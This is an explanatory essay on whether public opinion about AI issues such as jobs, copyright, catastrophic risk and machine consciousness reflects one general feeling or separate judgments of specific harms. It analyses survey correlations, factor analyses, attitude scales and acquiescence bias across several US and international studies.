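# Do Public Attitudes to AI Follow a General Feeling or Specific Harms?

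## What would it mean for opinion on AI to follow a general feeling?

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) covers many separate issues, including whether AI will destroy jobs, whether companies may train it on copyrighted books and pictures, whether it could cause a catastrophe, and whether a machine could be conscious. The facts behind each issue are different, so a person could reasonably be alarmed about one and indifferent to another. But someone who has never thought about machine consciousness will often still give an answer when an interviewer asks about it. They may base that answer on their general feeling about AI, which is their overall liking or dislike of it. Psychologists call this feeling "affect".

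The source of people's opinions matters to anyone who wants public support for a particular AI safety policy. Support based on a judgment about one harm should last about as long as people believe in that harm, whereas support based on dislike of AI could fade if people came to like AI, even if the harm were just as likely as before.

### Three accounts

The general-feeling account holds that people's opinions on separate AI issues mostly express one overall feeling about AI. For example, a man who finds chatbots creepy might also expect AI to cause layoffs, think AI art is theft, and say he wouldn't rule out extinction. He hasn't looked into any of these issues, and his opinions on them come from the feeling he already had. That feeling may just be a matter of taste, or he may have come to see AI as wrong in itself, a change that psychologists call moralization.

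On the specific-harm account, people judge each AI issue on its own risks and benefits. An illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators wants the law to stop companies from training AI on her drawings. She is also glad that her hospital uses AI to check scans, and she has no view on machine consciousness.

On the shared-cause account, opinions on AI still go together, but because of something wider than AI, such as distrust of companies or faith in science. For example, a retired union organizer might expect large firms to cut staff, use other people's work without paying and skimp on safety tests. He would say much the same of a chemicals company, and has no particular feeling about AI. Distrust of this kind is common. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), only 27% of US adults said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly.

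All three can be partly true, even of the same person. The illustrator may start with a grievance about copyright and end up disliking everything to do with AI. So the useful question is how much of opinion each account explains, and on which issues.

### The affect heuristic

The general-feeling account draws on research into older technologies. The actual risks and benefits of activities probably rise together, since society tends to forbid activities that are dangerous and useless. But Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit*, found that people tended to see little benefit in activities they thought risky, and little risk in those they thought beneficial. They measured this link in two ways and found it robust. It also depended on a person's overall evaluation of the activity. People who liked an activity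 tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the reverse. Judging how risky or useful something is by how one feels about it is called the affect heuristic.

That study left another explanation open. People might weigh risk against benefit and then report the net result on both scales, which would produce the same pattern without any feeling. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments designed to distinguish between these explanations.

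In the first study, 54 psychology students in Australia rated 23 activities and technologies, from cigarettes to nuclear power plants, separately for risk and benefit. About half had around five seconds per item, with an on-screen countdown, and the others had no time limit. Time pressure leaves less room for weighing things up, so if feeling produces the link between risk and benefit ratings, time pressure should strengthen it. Correlation measures how far two answers rise and fall together across people, on a scale from -1 to 1; a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises. As predicted, the average correlation between risk and benefit across the 23 items was stronger for the hurried students (-0.37) than for the others (-0.12). For alcoholic drinks, it was -0.71 compared with 0.07. The sample was small, though, and when the researchers instead calculated a correlation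 within each student's own ratings, the gap was narrower (-0.45 compared with -0.33) and at the edge of statistical significance.

The second experiment bears more directly on AI because it tested whether changing one belief also changed another. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the group, the texts argued that the risk was high, the risk was low, the benefit was high or the benefit was low. Each text discussed only risk or only benefit. For example, the high-benefit text on nuclear power covered fuel supply and economic growth but not accidents.

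After students read the high-benefit texts, their average risk rating fell for all three technologies. If people judged risk and benefit separately, a text about benefit should not have changed their risk ratings. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61, and also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text had not argued for benefits. Texts that played benefits down raised perceived risk only for natural gas.

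These averages describe a real tendency, but one with many individual exceptions. A text moved the rating it targeted in the intended direction in only half of 657 trials. Within that half, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. The second experiment also did not measure feeling itself. Some students could have inferred high benefit from low risk by reasoning (a plant that seldom breaks down supplies more electricity), and Finucane and colleagues grant that their studies do not rule out deliberate thought. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* replicated the basic result with two well-powered studies and a stricter analysis, again finding a strong negative link between judgments of risk and benefit across the three technologies.

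Research on genetically modified food complicates the shared-cause account. People who trust a technology's regulators tend to accept the technology. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, used three sets of data from the British public to test whether trust leads to acceptance or acceptance leads to trust. The second explanation fit better, so trust looked more like an expression of how acceptable people already found the food than a cause of it. Affect also accounted for much of the overlap among perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptability. Comparing models gives weaker evidence about cause than an experiment would. Even so, the finding suggests that people who distrust AI companies may do so because they already dislike AI.

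### What correlation can and cannot show

Suppose that three people rate how much they worry about four AI issues, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely).

| | Jobs | Copyright | Catastrophic risk | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Carla | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Ana worries most about every issue and Carla least, always by the same margin, so the correlation between any two columns is exactly 1, the highest possible. Yet all three people score six points higher on worry about jobs than on worry about consciousness, which is three times the two-point gap between Ana and Carla.

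There is no contradiction, because calculating a correlation begins with subtracting each issue's average from its ratings. The correlation then measures whether people who are above average on one issue are also above average on another. If Ana instead rated consciousness 2, Ben 1 and Carla 3, the average for consciousness would still be 2, but its correlation with jobs would drop from 1 to -0.5. Differences in how much each person worries can therefore vary independently of differences in how much each issue worries people overall, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

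For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) drew up 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade and had 1,100 people in Germany each rate a random 15 of them. Researchers can average the same ratings by person to measure each person's general outlook on AI, or by statement to measure the public's view of each topic.

In real surveys, the differences between issues are large. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on two survey waves of about 1,300 US adults each. It found that 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% expected a negative one. For personal privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive effect and 69% a negative one. Like the six-point gap in the example, these differences alone do not refute the general-feeling account.

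With dozens of issues there are too many correlations to read one by one. Factor analysis is a statistical method that asks how few hidden variables, or factors, could account for all of them. If one factor is enough, each answer is a sum of three parts:

answer = average for the issue + (loading × the person's position on the factor) + remainder

An issue's loading measures how strongly answers on it reflect the general factor. The rest of each answer reflects the person's particular view of that issue. If the answers are standardized, the correlation between two issues should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. If answers on jobs and copyright correlate much more strongly than their loadings imply, one factor is not enough to explain them.

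Researchers have found one dominant factor in concerns about AI, but the calculation doesn't show what that factor represents. It could be dislike of AI, distrust of companies, or acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with, or rating highly, whatever a survey asks.

### What each account predicts

Four tests help to separate the accounts.

| Test | General feeling | Specific harms | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
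| Correlation across issues | High, even between issues with little in common | Low, except between issues that involve the same harm | High, but much lower among people who share the same wider attitude |
| Differences between issues | Small in the strictest version; otherwise large but similar for everyone | Large, in line with the risks and benefits people see in each issue | Largest between issues that engage the wider attitude and issues that don't |
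| A personal stake | Little effect, unless it changes the overall feeling | A strong effect on the issue at stake and little on others | Little effect beyond that of the wider attitude |
| Changing one belief | Views on unrelated AI issues move too | Only that view moves, with whatever follows from it logically | Other views move only if the wider attitude does |

High correlations are evidence against the specific-harm account but don't distinguish between the other two. Differences between issues are weak evidence on their own, as the example of Ana, Ben and Carla shows. A personal stake is more informative, although a stake in one issue can also affect the overall feeling, as it does for the illustrator who turns against AI in general. The last test is the strongest because an experimenter who changes one belief at random knows what came first. It applies the logic of the Oregon experiment,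 which dealt with the risk and benefit of a single technology, to several AI issues.

Outside experiments, opinion on one AI issue can shift while the overall view of AI stays about the same, as the specific-harm account predicts. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed people in February to March and again in June to July 2026. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Most respondents took part in both waves, so a change in the sample is unlikely to explain the results.

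### Where US opinion stands

That overall verdict is negative in the United States, though how negative depends on the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data, compares five surveys from 2026. All five used probability samples, meaning that pollsters picked people at random instead of letting volunteers sign up. They included the June Pew Research Center survey described in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) and a March telephone poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The table gives the results of four of these surveys.

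| Survey | Question | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (McClain and Park) | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |

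In the fifth, an October survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every poll, but the ratio ranges from about 1.6 to 1 in Quinnipiac's to nearly 6 to 1 in Pew's. As Roser notes, much of this variation depends on whether a poll offers a middle answer. Gallup and Quinnipiac asked nearly the same question, but only Gallup let respondents say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and most did. In Quinnipiac's poll, the positive share was 25 points higher and the negative share 16 points higher. Many people who choose the middle answer seem to lean positive when they have to pick a side, although the polls also differed in date and method.

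A poll by NBC News avoids that difficulty because the same 1,000 registered voters answered two questions. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 26% held a favorable view of AI and 46% a negative one, while 34% thought its benefits outweighed its costs and 57% thought its costs outweighed its benefits. In contrast, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reported a July HarrisX poll in which 56% of voters were favorable and 36% unfavorable. That result conflicts with the NBC poll and all five surveys that Roser compared.

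The longest of these trends is Pew's. The share of Americans more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has barely moved since, but it has risen among younger adults. McClain and Park found that between 2024 and 2026 it rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

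## Do people who worry about one AI issue worry about the others?

In recent US surveys that asked about several AI worries, people who were more worried than average about one issue tended to be more worried than average about the others. The general-feeling and shared-cause accounts both predict this. But the link is loose, and many people are very worried about one issue and fairly relaxed about another, so the specific-harm account could also be partly right.

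### The Clearer Thinking study

The most direct evidence comes from Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making. In October 2025 it surveyed 403 US adults through Positly, an online platform that recruits people for studies. Travis M. presents the results in *Study Report*.

Participants rated 16 possible concerns about AI, shown one at a time in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Some were everyday annoyances, such as low-quality AI content and people passing off AI work as their own. Others included job losses, plagiarism of human work, autonomous weapons, suffering by AI systems, and superintelligence, meaning AI that drastically surpasses human abilities in every domain.

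All 120 pairwise correlations among the 16 concerns were positive, with an average of 0.48. Each was statistically significant at p < 0.002, which in a sample of this size means a correlation of at least about 0.15. A factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for about half of the variance in people's answers.

Travis M. concludes that it makes sense to speak of a person's overall level of concern about AI, and measures it by averaging the person's 16 ratings. Three-quarters of participants averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). Twelve personal characteristics, including age, education, income and politics, together explained only 8% of the variation in this average. Women and people who called themselves spiritual worried slightly more.

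Conservatives were about as worried about AI overall as progressives, but they worried a little less about AI increasing inequality (a correlation of -0.22 with conservatism) and about AI bias and discrimination (-0.16). Travis M. suggests that conservatives' views on inequality and discrimination outside AI carry over to these two issues. A general feeling about AI wouldn't produce that pattern on its own, because it should affect the other 14 concerns too.

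On average, people worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Job losses ranked fourth, plagiarism ninth, superintelligence thirteenth and AI suffering last, well below the rest. Many issues ranked next to each other were too close to order with confidence.

About half the study's participants, chosen at random, read only a one-sentence definition of each concern. The others also read a longer description with examples, such as the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for plagiarism. Average concern was 0.14 points higher on the five-point scale among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

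Even if people judge each issue on its details, the longer texts may have had little effect because many participants had already made up their minds about each issue. In the sample, 74% said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI. Some of the longer texts also gave both sides. For example, the one on plagiarism ended by noting that people disagree about whether imitating an artist's style counts. Each group read the same kind of text for all 16 concerns, so the comparison can't show whether learning about one issue changes views of another.

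Participants also rated their overall concern about AI at the start and end, to show whether reading about so many dangers made them more worried. At the start, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Travis M. does not report how these answers changed.

### What a correlation of 0.48 means

The study's two main results, an average correlation of 0.48 and a factor that holds half the variance, sound like separate pieces of evidence. They are nearly the same fact, because the first largely determines the second:

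first factor's share = (1 + (number of questions - 1) × average correlation) / number of questions

This formula averages a question's correlation with every question on the list, including its correlation of 1 with itself. With 16 questions and an average correlation of 0.48, it gives (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16, or 51%. The formula is exact if every pair of questions correlates equally, and otherwise the true share is a little higher.

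A share of 51% is still well above the roughly 6% of the variance (one-sixteenth) that each factor would hold if the 16 concerns were unrelated. But it is a poor measure of how well one worry predicts another. The usual measure is the square of the correlation, and 0.48 squared is 0.23. So if job losses and plagiarism are a typical pair, how worried someone is about job losses accounts for only about 23% of the variation in how worried they are about plagiarism.

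| Average correlation among 16 questions | Share held by the first factor | Variation in one answer that another accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 16% | 1% |
| 0.30 | 34% | 9% |
| **0.48** | **51%** | **23%** |
| 0.70 | 72% | 49% |

Knowing how much someone worries about jobs would reduce the typical error in guessing their worry about plagiarism by only about 12%. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 66% of people who worry more than average about jobs would also worry more than average about plagiarism, compared with 50% if the two worries were unrelated.

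The general factor predicts an answer better than any other single answer does. If all 16 concerns have the same loading on the factor, that loading must be about 0.69, because the product of two loadings should equal the correlation of 0.48 between two answers. The factor then accounts for 48% of the variance in each answer, and the remaining 52% is specific to that question.

Some of that 52% is noise, though, such as careless clicks and wavering between "somewhat" and "moderately" concerned, rather than people's considered views of each issue. Noise weakens correlations. If it made up 30% of the variance in each rating, the correlation between people's underlying opinions would be 0.48 / 0.7, or about 0.69, and one opinion would account for nearly half of the variation in another. The 30% is only illustrative, because nobody rated the same concern twice and so the noise can't be measured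 directly. The general factor could therefore explain about half of what people think about each issue, or well over half.

### Other surveys of AI concerns

The average correlation is almost the same in an earlier survey, though it has to be calculated. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 US adults in May 2024 how worried they were about eight possible outcomes of AI. These included losing a satisfying job, scams, excessive policing of certain communities and robots becoming conscious. Another was that kindergarten children taught to read by robots that look like furry kittens would come to prefer the robots to people. They also asked, in five separate questions, whether AI would have a negative or positive impact on jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life.

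Both sets had high internal consistency, meaning people's answers within each set tended to be correlated. Cronbach's alpha, the standard measure, normally runs from 0 to 1 and was 0.87 for the eight concerns and 0.92 for the five impacts. A factor analysis of the impacts found a single factor.

These figures look much higher than 0.48, but alpha rises with the number of questions even if the correlations among them stay the same. If the questions vary about equally, the average correlation can be worked out from alpha:

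average correlation = alpha / (number of questions - (number of questions - 1) × alpha)

This gives about 0.46 for the eight concerns, close to Clearer Thinking's 0.48, and about 0.70 for the five impacts. One possible reason for the gap is that the impact questions named only broad areas, such as "education", so people had little to go on except their overall view of AI. By contrast, someone who reads about the kitten robots can also draw on their opinion of kindergartens.

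Neither sample was random, but *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) used one that was. It analyzed 5,255 US adults' answers to an August 2024 Pew survey on six concerns: bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job losses. People who worried more about any one of these also tended to worry more about each of the others. Cramér's V for each pair was between 0.33 and 0.45. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is usually lower than a correlation would be for the same five-point answers.

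Rafe and colleagues then used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. They settled on four groups:

- The largest (43% of adults) mostly answered "very concerned" on all six issues.
- The next largest (29%) was more alarmed still.
- A third group (18%) mostly answered "somewhat concerned" on all six.
- The smallest (11%) gave scattered answers, many of them at the unconcerned end.

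The groups differed mainly in their overall level of worry. No group feared for jobs but not for privacy. Smaller groups of that kind may exist, since the statistical fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most Rafe and colleagues tried. They rejected a five-group version partly because one group would have contained only 1.5% of the sample. The more worried groups also saw local driving hazards such as speeding as more serious, so some of the pattern may reflect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey questions regardless of their content.

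One result in the same data doesn't fit well with the general-feeling account. Pew also asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI overall. Answers to that question were more weakly linked to the six concerns (0.20 to 0.27) than the concerns were to one another. If each worry expressed a person's liking or dislike of AI, their answer about AI overall should be closely linked to all six. The question is a coarse measure because it offered only three answers, but what the worries have in common may still not be quite the same as a general feeling about AI.

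US adults who agree more strongly that AI poses significant danger also tend to agree more strongly that its ethical problems are a concern, according to a survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities. From February to April 2025, 2,818 adults rated statements about AI from -3 to 3, and on average they agreed with both of these (1.2 for danger and 1.4 for ethical problems). Specialists often treat the two concerns as rivals. Some focus on catastrophic risks, others on ethical problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations, and the two camps have sometimes disparaged each other.

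Half of these respondents saw a different ethics statement, which gave ethical problems priority over more speculative harms. Read literally, it partly conflicts with the statement about danger. Agreement with the two still correlated positively, but less strongly than when the ethics statement made no such comparison. Many respondents seem to have used both statements to express concern about AI. They weren't simply agreeing with everything, because agreement that AI development should speed up correlated negatively with agreement with the other statements.

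### Why another analysis found twelve factors

Not every analysis finds one dominant factor. In a conference presentation, *The Nature of Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Among Mass Publics*, Urbina and Smirnov (2024) tested whether attitudes to AI have a single dimension. They analyzed more than 50 questions, mostly about social media algorithms, facial recognition and driverless vehicles, that Pew had asked over 5,000 US adults in November 2021. They extracted 12 factors that together explained roughly 60% of the variance. Correlations among the attitudes were mostly low to moderate.

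Attitudes to facial recognition alone split into four factors: public surveillance, bias, policing and commercial uses. So people who objected to one use of the technology didn't necessarily object to the others. This is much closer to the specific-harm account than to the idea of a general feeling about AI.

The Pew and Clearer Thinking results conflict partly because the surveys asked different numbers of questions per issue. Clearer Thinking asked one question about plagiarism. A factor needs several questions whose answers are correlated, so an opinion specific to plagiarism could show up only in the variance that the factors didn't explain. Pew asked several questions about each technology, so opinions about a particular technology could form their own factor.

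The effect can be large even if the underlying opinions are the same. Imagine a survey with three questions on each of four issues, where questions on the same issue correlate at 0.75 and questions on different issues correlate at 0.48, the Clearer Thinking average. The first factor then accounts for 57% of the variance, and the next three each account for 1.06 times as much variance as a single question. A common rule, which Urbina and Smirnov used along with a visual check, is to keep every factor that accounts for more variance than a single question, which here means keeping all four. From the same answers, one researcher could therefore correctly report a dominant general factor and another could correctly report four factors.

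However, counting rules can't explain all of the disagreement. The four factors in that imaginary survey would correlate with one another at about 0.64, which is higher than the mostly low to moderate correlations that Urbina and Smirnov found. Some of the disagreement must come from which questions Pew asked, how and when it asked them, or whom it surveyed.

The most important of these is probably what the questions asked about. Clearer Thinking asked only about harms, while Pew asked people to evaluate particular uses of AI, and people who worry about AI don't always oppose its use. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. People who saw more risk in AI supported these uses more, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that some respondents may have seen military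 AI as risky but strategically necessary.

Question format probably affects the strength of these links too. Clearer Thinking's participants used the same five-point scale 16 times in a row, which tends to make answers more alike, whereas the Pew questions varied in format. In the 2024 Pew data, the six concerns shared a scale and were much more strongly linked with one another than with questions in other formats. But those other questions also covered different subjects, such as trust in AI and its regulation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

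The effect of the survey's date is harder to assess. The survey took place in November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, and Urbina and Smirnov themselves warn that the questions may be out of date. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 45% of Americans were equally concerned and excited about AI in 2021, compared with 37% in June 2026, although the question's wording changed slightly. In 2021, people may have had a less developed overall view of AI to apply to each issue. Testing this would require asking the 2021 questions again.

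The difference in samples is the least likely explanation. Clearer Thinking's sample was small and came from a recruitment platform, but the sampling error on a correlation of 0.48 among 403 people is only about 0.08 either way. Rafe and colleagues also found that concerns were correlated in a much larger Pew sample. The two Pew analyses suggest that people have a fairly general level of worry about AI's harms but more specific opinions about its uses.

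### Copyright, jobs, safety and consciousness in one survey

The best test would ask a representative sample of the public about copyright, jobs, catastrophic risk and machine consciousness, then report how the answers correlate. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this. Clearer Thinking covered all four issues, if AI suffering stands in for consciousness, but its sample was not representative. Palm and colleagues asked about jobs and conscious robots but not copyright. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, not the public. It asked whether companies should be free to train AI on publicly available text and images, and collected worries about jobs and existential risk.

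Copyright may be missing from public surveys partly because few people bring it up themselves. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) reports fears that 330 US adults described in their own words. The sample matched the population on age, sex, ethnicity and political views. Reduced employment came up 144 times, AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times and AI gaining consciousness 19 times. Copyright was not among the 12 themes, each of which included fears from at least ten participants. Many people may form an opinion on copyright only when an interviewer raises it, and such opinions are the most likely to reflect a general feeling about AI.

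Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, reports a survey that asked each of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over about 20 possible harms from AI. The survey ran in November and December 2025, and the results were weighted to match the population. Anthropic published the share of people worried about various harms, such as 64% for job losses, but not the correlations between these worries.

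Anthropic's comparisons between groups give some sign of a general level of worry. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. Daily users at work were also less likely than people who never used AI at work to fear that people will become unable to think for themselves (46% compared with 62%). People who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the public about all 20 harms, which Anthropic thinks probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. These group averages can't show whether the same individuals worry about several harms, but Anthropic could find out from the answers it already has.

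## Is it one feeling, or do hope and fear vary separately?

People who expect more good from AI tend to fear it less, but many are both hopeful and worried, so hope and fear aren't simply two ends of one scale. The Clearer Thinking survey covered only worries, so it couldn't show whether its general factor was dislike of AI, a fear that can exist alongside hope, or a habit of giving high ratings. Questionnaires that also measure hope can help separate these explanations.

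### Three scales, three answers

Psychologists have built several questionnaires to measure general attitudes to AI, and they disagree about how many feelings there are to measure.

Schepman and Rodway (2020), in *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, found two feelings, one positive and one negative. They gave 32 statements to 99 UK workers in May 2019 and kept 20 for their scale (GAAIS). Twelve are positive ("Artificial Intelligence is exciting") and eight are negative ("I find Artificial Intelligence sinister"). The two sets formed separate factors with a correlation of -0.59. A single general factor accounted for only 48% of the variance that the statements shared, far below the usual threshold of 85%, so Schepman and Rodway advise against averaging all 20 answers into one score.

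Krägeloh (2025) also found two dimensions, using 96 candidate statements and a larger sample of 604 US adults. Krägeloh first tried to put all the statements on one scale using Rasch analysis, which tests whether each statement fits a single underlying dimension. Removing the worst-fitting statements step by step left 14, all positive. Krägeloh then analyzed the positive and negative statements separately. The final AI Attitudes Inventory has eight positive statements, such as one that AI could improve healthcare, and eight negative ones, such as "I am concerned that AI will harm humanity and society". The correlation between the two scores was only -0.29.

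In *Attitudes Towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) designed a scale, ATTARI-12, to measure a single attitude. It has six positive statements ("AI will make this world a better place") and six negative ones ("I am afraid of AI"). They tested it on 490 US adults from an online platform. A model with one factor fit the answers poorly, but it fit well once they allowed for something extra that the negative statements shared, which they attributed to wording.

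| | GAAIS | AI Attitudes Inventory | ATTARI-12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 12 positive, 8 negative | 8 positive, 8 negative | 6 positive, 6 negative |
| Sample | 99 UK workers | 604 US adults | 490 US adults |
| Fit | Two factors: acceptable (RMSEA 0.06) | Each half fits on its own; together they don't | One factor: poor (RMSEA 0.15); with a wording factor: good (0.06) |
| Correlation between hope and fear | -0.59 | -0.29 | About -0.69 |

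RMSEA measures how far a model's predicted correlations are from the real ones, and values below about 0.08 are acceptable. The -0.69 is calculated from the loadings that Stein and colleagues published, and it shows that the "one-factor" and "two-factor" scales differ less than their labels suggest. All three correlations are clearly negative but well short of the -1 that perfect opposites would produce.

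The differences among them probably come largely from the choice of statements. Some in ATTARI-12 express an overall verdict, such as "AI has more disadvantages than advantages". It would be odd to agree with that and also expect AI to make the world better. Most statements in the AI Attitudes Inventory are about a particular benefit or danger, and a person can consistently believe that AI will improve healthcare and that criminals will use it for cyberattacks. The Inventory's answer options may also matter, because four of the five express some degree of agreement.

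### What a habit of saying yes can do

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, complicates all of these results. It makes worries look more closely related than they are and hope and fear look less opposed.

Suppose eight people rate from 1 to 5 their worry that AI will destroy jobs, their worry about AI consciousness, and their hope that AI will create jobs. Their real opinions on the two worries are unrelated, and their hope about jobs is the exact opposite of their worry about jobs. Four of them answer frankly, while the other four hold the same opinions but rate everything two points higher.

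| | Worry: jobs | Worry: consciousness | Hope: jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Frank 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Frank 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Frank 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Yes-sayer 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Yes-sayer 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Yes-sayer 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Yes-sayer 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Among the frank people, the two worries have a correlation of 0, and hope and worry about jobs have a correlation of -1. Across all eight people, the correlation between the two worries is 0.5, about the same as the Clearer Thinking average, and the correlation between hope and worry about jobs is 0. A researcher who ran a factor analysis on many such answers could wrongly conclude that there is a general factor of worry, and that hope is a separate factor rather than the same opinion in reverse.

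A two-point habit in half the population is extreme. If the yes-sayers added only one point, the correlations would be 0.2 and -0.6.

### Correcting for it

The simplest remedy is to include as many negative statements as positive ones in a scale. Researchers can then reverse the scores on the negative statements before averaging, so that a yes-sayer's extra points cancel out. In the table, subtracting hope from worry about jobs gives Frank 1 and Yes-sayer 1 the same score, -2. ATTARI-12 is balanced in this way, but the Clearer Thinking survey had no reversed questions.

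Balanced wording corrects a person's total score but not the correlations between individual answers. To account for those correlations, researchers can use a bifactor model, in which each answer reflects a general factor and a narrower one that is unrelated to it. Stein and colleagues added a narrower wording factor for the negative statements. The general factor accounted for 79% of the variance the two factors explained, and the wording factor accounted for 21%.

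That 79% is an average over all 12 statements. For the six negative ones, the published loadings give the general factor about 58% and the wording factor 42%. Because the positive statements had no wording factor, the general factor is tied most closely to what they measure, which is roughly hope. The "wording" factor captures whatever else the negative statements share. That could be acquiescence or careless reading, but it could also be real fear that a lack of hope doesn't explain. To tell these apart, a scale would need to pair each fear with its reversal, for example by asking both whether AI will harm privacy and whether it will leave privacy intact. None of the three scales does this systematically.

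Juranek and Pochwatko (2026), in *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety*, repeated the analysis with a Polish translation of ATTARI-12 and 332 participants. A one-factor model again fit poorly, and adding a wording factor helped but wasn't enough. The model fit well only after they added three more factors, for thoughts, emotions and intended behavior. Their study also suggests that careless answering can be common, since 42% of participants on one recruitment platform failed a question that told them to select "strongly agree". Juranek and Pochwatko excluded these people but suspect that some careless answers remained.

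Even a shared opening phrase can make people's answers to different statements more alike. Krägeloh's positive statements fit a single dimension only after the analysis grouped four that began with "I believe", and the negative statements did so only after it grouped those that began with "I am". Krägeloh still argues that wording alone can't explain why hope and fear separated.

Some researchers leave out negative statements to save time. Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2024) used only positive statements in *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, which surveyed 1,083 people in Germany about AI in work, healthcare and education. A general factor accounted for 67% of the variance the answers shared. The researchers found little sign that people chose the same option throughout or favored the middle or the extremes. But these checks don't directly measure acquiescence,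 the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, so some of the 67% could come from it.

### How much of the clustering survives

The correlation between hope and fear puts a ceiling on how much acquiescence can explain. Assume that hope and fear are really perfect opposites, and that acquiescence is the only reason their measured correlation isn't -1. Then:

largest share due to acquiescence = (1 + correlation between hope and fear) / 2

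In the eight-person example the correlation was 0, so the calculated share is one-half. This is correct, because acquiescence accounts for half of the variance in each column. If hope and fear are in fact partly separate, there is less for acquiescence to explain, so its share is smaller.

Acquiescence accounts for less than half of what the answers on each side have in common. The formula puts its share at no more than about 36% for the AI Attitudes Inventory, 20% for GAAIS and 16% for ATTARI-12.

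If the same ceilings applied to the Clearer Thinking survey, its average correlation of 0.48 would fall to about 0.37 using the Inventory's figure, or 0.44 using ATTARI-12's, and the general factor's share of the variance would fall from 51% to between 41% and 47%. These estimates are rough, because the survey's repetitive format may have made acquiescence stronger. But acquiescence could produce the whole correlation only if it made up nearly half of the variance in every answer. Hope and fear would then appear almost unrelated even if they were perfect opposites, and in all three scales they are clearly opposed.

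### A tool or a force acting on society

People may also seem to hold contradictory views of AI because they are thinking of different things. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the newsletter Second Raven, describes an October 30, 2025 survey of 500 US adults, matched to the census. Participants said whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing when they answered.

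Most had pictured generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic. The bigger divide was between people who had considered only AI's effects on individuals, such as saving time, and the 36% who had considered at least some effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance.

| What people considered | Benefits outweigh drawbacks | Drawbacks outweigh benefits |
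|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 50% | 20% |

Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers, and predicts that opinion will turn against AI as its effects on society become more visible. The study's design can't support either claim. It didn't randomly assign participants to think about themselves or about society, and the interviewer asked for their reasons only after they had answered. Someone who already disliked AI might have mentioned job losses to justify a negative answer. A better test would tell a random half of participants to consider their own use of AI and the other half its effects on the country, then compare the two groups' answers.

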